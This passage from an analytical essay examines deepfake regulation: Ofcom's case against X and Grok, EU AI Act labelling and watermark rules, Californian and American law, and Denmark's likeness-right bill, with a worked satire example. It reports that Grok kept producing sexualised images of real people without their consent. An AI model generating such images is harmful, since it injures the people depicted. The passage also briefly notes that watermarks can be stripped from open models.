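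On the same day, Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate the standalone version of Grok for creating illegal images. The Online Safety Act covers services where users share things with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. An image that a chatbot makes for one person, without searching the web, is generally outside the Act unless it is pornographic, and even then the duty is to keep children from seeing it. Ofcom's powers over the same image would therefore depend on whether the user asked Grok for it on X or in the separate app.

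Ofcom then tested the product itself. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records that Ofcom announced an audit of X and Grok for February and March, using accounts and devices controlled by its researchers. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images were still on the service. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) adds that Reuters had found Grok still making sexualised images of people even when the user said those people had not consented. The article appeared in October, but Reuters may have run the test months earlier.

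On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and complaints. It had found that people using some accounts could see pornography without proving their age. This fault was unrelated to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it as soon as Ofcom raised it. In early December the main case was still open after almost eleven months, with no provisional finding against X.

xAI's defence puts the responsibility on users. In July 2026 it sued a man in South Carolina for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material and non-consensual sexual images. Its complaint called Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control", as Novak (2026), in *Elon Musk Trained Grok Users to Expect Sexual Deepfakes*, reported. The man, if he did it, is certainly responsible. But "neutral tool" is a much better description of code that someone runs on their own computer. Grok runs on a company's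 servers, and the company can refuse a request before any image exists. The complaint also said that xAI had helped to get at least 244 users arrested over child abuse material, which is hard to square with the idea that it has no control over what people do with Grok.

Ajder set out his ideas about friction two years before Grok launched, and they fit it badly. Friction depends on respectable companies standing between the public and a disreputable tool, so that an app store can remove it or a platform can ban it. But Musk's companies were both the platform and the toolmaker, and the public already had access to the tool. Ajder's criticism of a face-swapping website he found in 2021 applies better to Grok. He told Jezebel that the site "had no guardrails" and that its makers probably knew how people would use it. Banning a general chatbot would be excessive because it has many other uses,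 but it needs guardrails just as much.

Blocking is the clearest example of the difference. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to stop doing business with a site, or internet providers to block it. The public would lose almost nothing of value if a court blocked a DeepNude clone, but blocking X would cut off millions of people from lawful news and argument because of what some users did with one feature. Ofcom said in February that the law sets a high bar for such orders and that it was unlikely to seek them routinely, given their effect on free expression. Nolan (2026), in *U.K. investigation into X over allegedly illegal deepfakes*, reported that even the investigation risked a free speech battle with the United States.

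A mainstream company is easier to regulate in one respect, because it has a known address, revenue to fine and engineers who can change the product, as the quick repair to X's age checks showed. In January, Britain had no legal duty that covered making the image, wherever the user asked for it. The Crime and Policing Act lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to "AI services", including chatbots, but in June Osborne Clarke described this as only groundwork. Ministers should use the power to require any company that runs an image generator to take reasonable steps to stop it from undressing real people. That duty would not reach a model running on someone's own computer, where the friction Ajder recommends is still the best option available.

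## How can law require honesty about synthetic media and still protect satire and art?

Speaking to Angler in 2021, Ajder opposed banning the technology behind deepfakes, which film-makers, advertisers and comedians also use. Without a ban, lawmakers need another way to distinguish satire from deception, and labelling is the obvious one. Ajder had already suggested this in 2019, when he told the European Science-Media Hub that satire fell outside his definition of a deepfake "if done responsibly and with proper labelling".

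He returned to the problem in *Just Joking!*, a December 2021 report he wrote with the film scholar Joshua Glick. The human rights group WITNESS produced it with a studio at the MIT Open Documentary Lab, which said the findings came from an analysis of more than 70 recent deepfakes, satirical and otherwise.

### When a joke is an excuse

Some people use satire to get away with abuse. WITNESS's *DEEPFAKES AND SATIRE REPORT RELEASED* describes comedy as "both a sword and a shield" for people who attack marginalised communities, and says they increasingly plead "just joking!" after a video has done harm. A court therefore has to look at the video and how it was presented, not just take the maker's word that it was satire.

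It is also unclear whom a satirist may imitate. WITNESS (2021) raised for discussion whether anyone ever needs consent to make a deepfake of a person in power, and whether realism should create a need for consent that ordinary impersonation does not. Requiring politicians' consent would be a bad rule, because the ones who most deserve mockery would refuse. But realism does matter, because a realistic video, unlike an impersonator in a wig, can pass for a real recording as soon as someone reposts it without the caption.

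The makers of the DeepTomCruise videos did not mean to deceive anyone and posted them in early 2021 on an account with that name. But Ajder and Glick (2021) say in *Deepfake Tools of the Trade*, an excerpt from the report, that the videos fooled some viewers once they spread more widely.

A prominent label inside the video would have helped, but Ajder and Glick worried that such labels can neutralise satire. They compared two artists who disagree about this. Stephanie Lepp's *Deep Reckonings* shows powerful men, including the American judge Brett Kavanaugh, wrestling with their conduct. Lepp adds watermarks, and disclaimers at both ends, and argues that a fake can move people who know it is fake. Bill Posters, whose *Spectre* shows celebrities and technology bosses boasting about manipulating their users, prefers no introductory text because he thinks it weakens the work. Ajder and Glick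 did not choose between them, writing that no single solution fits every case. They wrote that moderation could be so light that it spread confusion, or so aggressive that deepfake art could not be shown anywhere.

### The European Union's labelling rules

The EU's AI Act now requires labels. *EU AI Act* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick, explains the two most relevant duties in Article 50. A company that provides an AI generator must mark the generator's output in a form that software can read. Anyone who uses a generator professionally must tell viewers, visibly or audibly, when the result is a deepfake.

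A voluntary code of practice describes how companies can do the marking. For images, audio and video that people will share online, it requires both digitally signed metadata (a tamper-evident record attached to the file) and an imperceptible watermark (a pattern hidden in the picture or sound). Content Credentials, the provenance standard that Adobe promotes, is a form of signed metadata. Ajder has advised Adobe, but he had doubts about visible labels before that.

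A screenshot discards the metadata but often preserves the watermark, so one layer can survive when the other fails. Companies that sign the code must also offer a free detector, and they have until February 2027 to make their detectors work with one another's marks. Until then, someone checking a suspicious video may have to try several detectors.

Article 50 partly answers a question Ajder raised in 2019, when he wondered whether the image processing in a phone camera makes a deepfake. The marking duty exempts standard editing, such as removing red eye or reducing noise, but covers swapping a face, reshaping a body or cloning a voice. However, Orrick's lists of examples, drawn from the European Commission's guidelines, include conversion between colour and black and white as both exempt and not exempt.

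The visible label covers more than what most people would call deepfakes, because the Act includes realistic fakes of places, objects and events. The test is whether the content would falsely appear authentic, and the Commission says in its guidelines to consider children, the elderly and people with little digital experience. The label must appear by the time a viewer first sees the content. Under the code, a video needs a label at the beginning, after interruptions and at regular intervals, and a note in the end credits is not enough.

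Makers of evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works must still disclose deepfakes, but they can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work, such as with an icon beside the frame of an online video or a notice at a gallery entrance. Ambiguous works don't qualify for this lighter rule. This is a problem for deadpan satire, which is often ambiguous on purpose.

National authorities can fine companies that break Article 50 up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, although small companies face the lower of the two. The duties have applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment reportedly gave companies whose generators were already on the market until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks.

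### Who will actually use the labels?

A dishonest person can leave the label off, and if he is acting privately he may not be breaking Article 50. The Act requires "deployers" to label deepfakes, but it does not count someone who uses AI for a personal, non-professional activity as a deployer. A man who fakes a video of his neighbour out of spite therefore does not have to label it, although a comedian who makes deepfakes for a living does. Other laws, such as defamation, may still apply to the fake video.

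The machine-readable mark is harder to avoid because the generator adds it automatically. But people who run an open model on their own computers can often remove the code that adds it, and heavy editing can damage a watermark. A missing mark is therefore very weak evidence that something came from a camera, even though a mark is good evidence that AI made it. Viewers who get used to labels may start to trust whatever doesn't have one, which would help the people who leave them off.

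The burden, meanwhile, falls on honest users. Mike Masnick made this objection in an August 2026 Techdirt post tagged *deepfakes*, arguing that the EU had legislated against a threat that "never really materialized". He was writing mainly about watermarks in text. The AI company Anthropic had just explained the watermarks for its own models, and he thought it had gone further than the law required.

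Masnick is more persuasive about text than about video. Many people use AI to help write something true, and a hidden mark could cast suspicion on them with little public benefit. But criminals already use realistic video and cloned voices to steal money, and a small icon is almost no burden to an honest advertiser. The visible label on realistic fakes of real people therefore seems worth keeping, though it shouldn't be expected to stop criminals.

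Artists have more to lose. *In Event of Moon Disaster*, an installation that Ajder and Glick discuss, plays a fabricated television report in which Richard Nixon announces that the Apollo 11 astronauts are stranded. The installation includes a "reveal", but under the EU rules a reveal at the end would come too late. A gallery would need a notice at the door, and visitors would lose some of the experience of being fooled. That loss is real but modest, since most visitors already know that the astronauts returned safely.

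*Roadrunner*, a documentary about the late chef Anthony Bourdain, is a better argument for disclosure. The film used a synthetic version of his voice to read a despairing email he had written, and its director did not tell the audience. He said Bourdain's widow had agreed to it, which she denied. People expect real recordings in documentaries, so a short notice at the start would have told viewers something they would want to know, with little harm to the film.

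### American courts and compulsory labels

American states have tried to apply similar rules to elections. Ajder and Glick describe an early California law, AB 730, which banned political deepfakes shortly before an election unless they carried a disclaimer or were clearly satire. In 2024 the state passed a stricter law, AB 2839, which required a label even on satire, in text as large as the largest text on the screen. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign advertisement with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, sued, saying the label would fill his entire screen.

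In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal judge blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025 for violating the First Amendment. The judge also struck down a companion law requiring large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes, because Section 230, a federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

The ruling on AB 2839 seems right. A label that covers the joke is close to a ban, and the state had a weak case for restricting political speech because Ajder has seen little evidence that deepfakes change election results. The EU's lighter rule for satire avoids the worst of the labeling problem because a small icon can go outside the picture.

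Congress has considered a different approach in the NO FAKES Act, which senators reintroduced in April 2025. It would create a federal likeness right, letting people control the use of their face, voice or appearance in realistic digital replicas. The right could last for up to 70 years after death, and platforms would have to remove unauthorised replicas after receiving a valid notice. The bill has exceptions for news, documentaries, satire and parody. It appears not to have become law.

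### Denmark's likeness right

Denmark has gone further with the same idea. In NPR's *Denmark introduces legislation to protect its citizens from AI deepfakes* (July 2025), Ajder called its proposal "really impressive and really powerful" for recognising that people must rethink what it means to be safe online, now that a few photos or a few seconds of audio are enough to clone someone. He also found it interesting that the proposal starts from the hijacking of a person's likeness, which harmful deepfakes have in common. But he thought it was too early to know whether it would work. He expected people to inundate platforms with takedown requests, and worried that some would use them against legitimate content. He also asked where the line on satire would fall for private individuals.

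The Danish Ministry of Culture's consultation draft from that summer, *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om ophavsret*, would amend the Copyright Act to ban publicly sharing a realistic, digitally generated imitation of a person's physical characteristics without that person's consent. The ban would last until 50 years after the person's death and would not cover imitations kept private. Satire, parody and social criticism would be exempt unless the imitation was misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests.

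Ajder suggested that the law might also change who controls ordinary photographs. He mentioned the singer Dua Lipa, who he believed had been sued by a photographer for posting a picture of herself. But the draft covers only digital imitations, so photographers would keep their rights in real pictures.

The draft also contains no criminal penalty. The person in the video would have to seek compensation in the civil courts, but would not have to prove that the publisher meant harm. Ajder disliked this arrangement for sexual deepfakes in 2021. Denmark already has a separate offence, punishable by up to six months in prison, for sharing manipulated material that improperly misrepresents someone. The offence also covers making such material if it is sexual.

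Most people would probably use the new right without going to court. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, explains that the right would work through the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets users notify platforms of illegal content. Users must explain precisely why the content is illegal, which can be difficult when a deepfake is neither sexual nor defamatory. The Danish law would give them a clear rule to cite.

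The same feature makes the flood of requests Ajder describes more likely, because it is meant to make valid requests easier to write. The Digital Services Act offers some protection against misuse. It requires platforms, except those run by the smallest companies, to let people appeal when their posts are removed and to temporarily stop processing notices from anyone who often sends plainly unfounded ones.

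Two cases in Ajder and Glick's report show the value and limits of an appeal system. The rapper Jay-Z claimed copyright infringement and asked YouTube to remove deepfakes of his voice reciting Shakespeare, but Google eventually refused. An appeal system is useful in disputes like that. But when the psychologist Jordan Peterson threatened to sue a website that let users generate speech in his voice, its owners gave in. An appeal system doesn't help creators who can't afford to test such a threat in court.

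Some lawyers object to using copyright law to regulate deepfakes. In *Spørgsmål 26* (2025), the Danish parliament's culture committee (Kulturudvalget) asked the minister to respond to Bernt Hugenholtz, a professor who had called the proposal the right idea in the wrong legal framework. *Copyright or personality rights?* (Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro, 2026) also examines the choice critically. Copyright is largely a system for trading creative works, and a face is not one. The objection has some merit, because the Danish draft lets people transfer the right to use an imitation by agreement, and a young actor might sign away more than he realises. But someone who wants a fake video removed quickly will care much less about which statute applies than about whether sharing the video is illegal.

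### The bill of October 2026

Zenia Stampe, the Danish culture minister, introduced the bill on 8 October 2026. Its basic design seems to have changed little since Ajder discussed it. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reported that satire, parody and criticism would still be legal unless they were misinformation that posed serious dangers to others. The starting date was 31 March 2026 in the consultation draft and 1 July in a later one. Stampe now hopes the law will take effect in the new year.

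That later version, the *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, added an exception for news reporting and a statement in its explanatory notes that interfering with satire requires more serious grounds than interfering with other material. Both drafts ban only imitations that people could confuse with reality, so a video that plainly states it is AI-generated would usually fall outside the ban.

Ajder's question about private individuals still has no clear answer. According to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026), Stampe admitted that drawing the line around satire would be difficult and said the courts would have to decide. Leaving it to the courts is probably unavoidable, but platforms will decide first, and most disputes will never reach a judge.

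### A minister and a private citizen

Suppose a professional comedian in Copenhagen, without asking for consent, makes a realistic AI video of a man boasting to the camera that he has never paid a train fare. In one version the man is the transport minister, and in the other he is an accountant unknown outside his town.

The AI Act sets the same rules for both versions. The generator's provider must mark the files, and the comedian must disclose that they are deepfakes. He can use the lighter label only if the satire is evident. An article in *Documentary* magazine, from the partnership behind *Just Joking!*, points out that satire relies on shared context. Viewers know that the minister runs the railways, so they are likely to get the joke. They know nothing about the accountant and may think the confession is real, so the comedian would be wise to give that version the full label.

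The Danish rules, if the final law follows the drafts, would separate the two cases further.

| How the comedian posts it | The minister | The accountant |
|---|---|---|
| With a clear AI label | Probably legal | Probably legal |
| Without a label, but as obvious satire | Probably legal, as criticism of power | Uncertain |
| Without a label, and viewers believe it | Depends on how serious the danger is | Probably illegal without his consent |

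The satire exception does not mention public figures, so in principle it covers jokes about the accountant as well as the minister. But a court would weigh the comedian's freedom of expression against the harm to the person in the video. A joke about a minister's privileges has obvious public value. The accountant could lose clients over a crime he didn't commit, and the joke has little to do with anyone in power. Even the minister could win if the video were dangerous enough, for example if it falsely announced a railway disaster and people got hurt trying to escape.

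Either man would start by sending the platform a notice asking it to remove the video. The minister's notice is easy to assess, since a moderator can look him up. For the other notice, the moderator has to guess whether the accountant is a public figure, whether he agreed to take part and whether the video is funny, possibly in a language the moderator doesn't read. A cautious company will often delete the video. That may be the right result for the accountant, but the company would also delete a good joke about a local councillor for the same reason.

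The label creates the opposite problem. If the comedian clearly labels the accountant's video as AI, nobody should mistake it for a recording, so the new right probably won't help the accountant even if the video humiliates him. He might still have a case under the existing offence of improper manipulation. Stampe has complained about a video someone made from her profile picture. She told B.T. that such a video might say "satire" at the end or appear on a satire page, but she still found it deeply intrusive to see her own face manipulated. Her bill would probably leave a clearly satirical video like that online.
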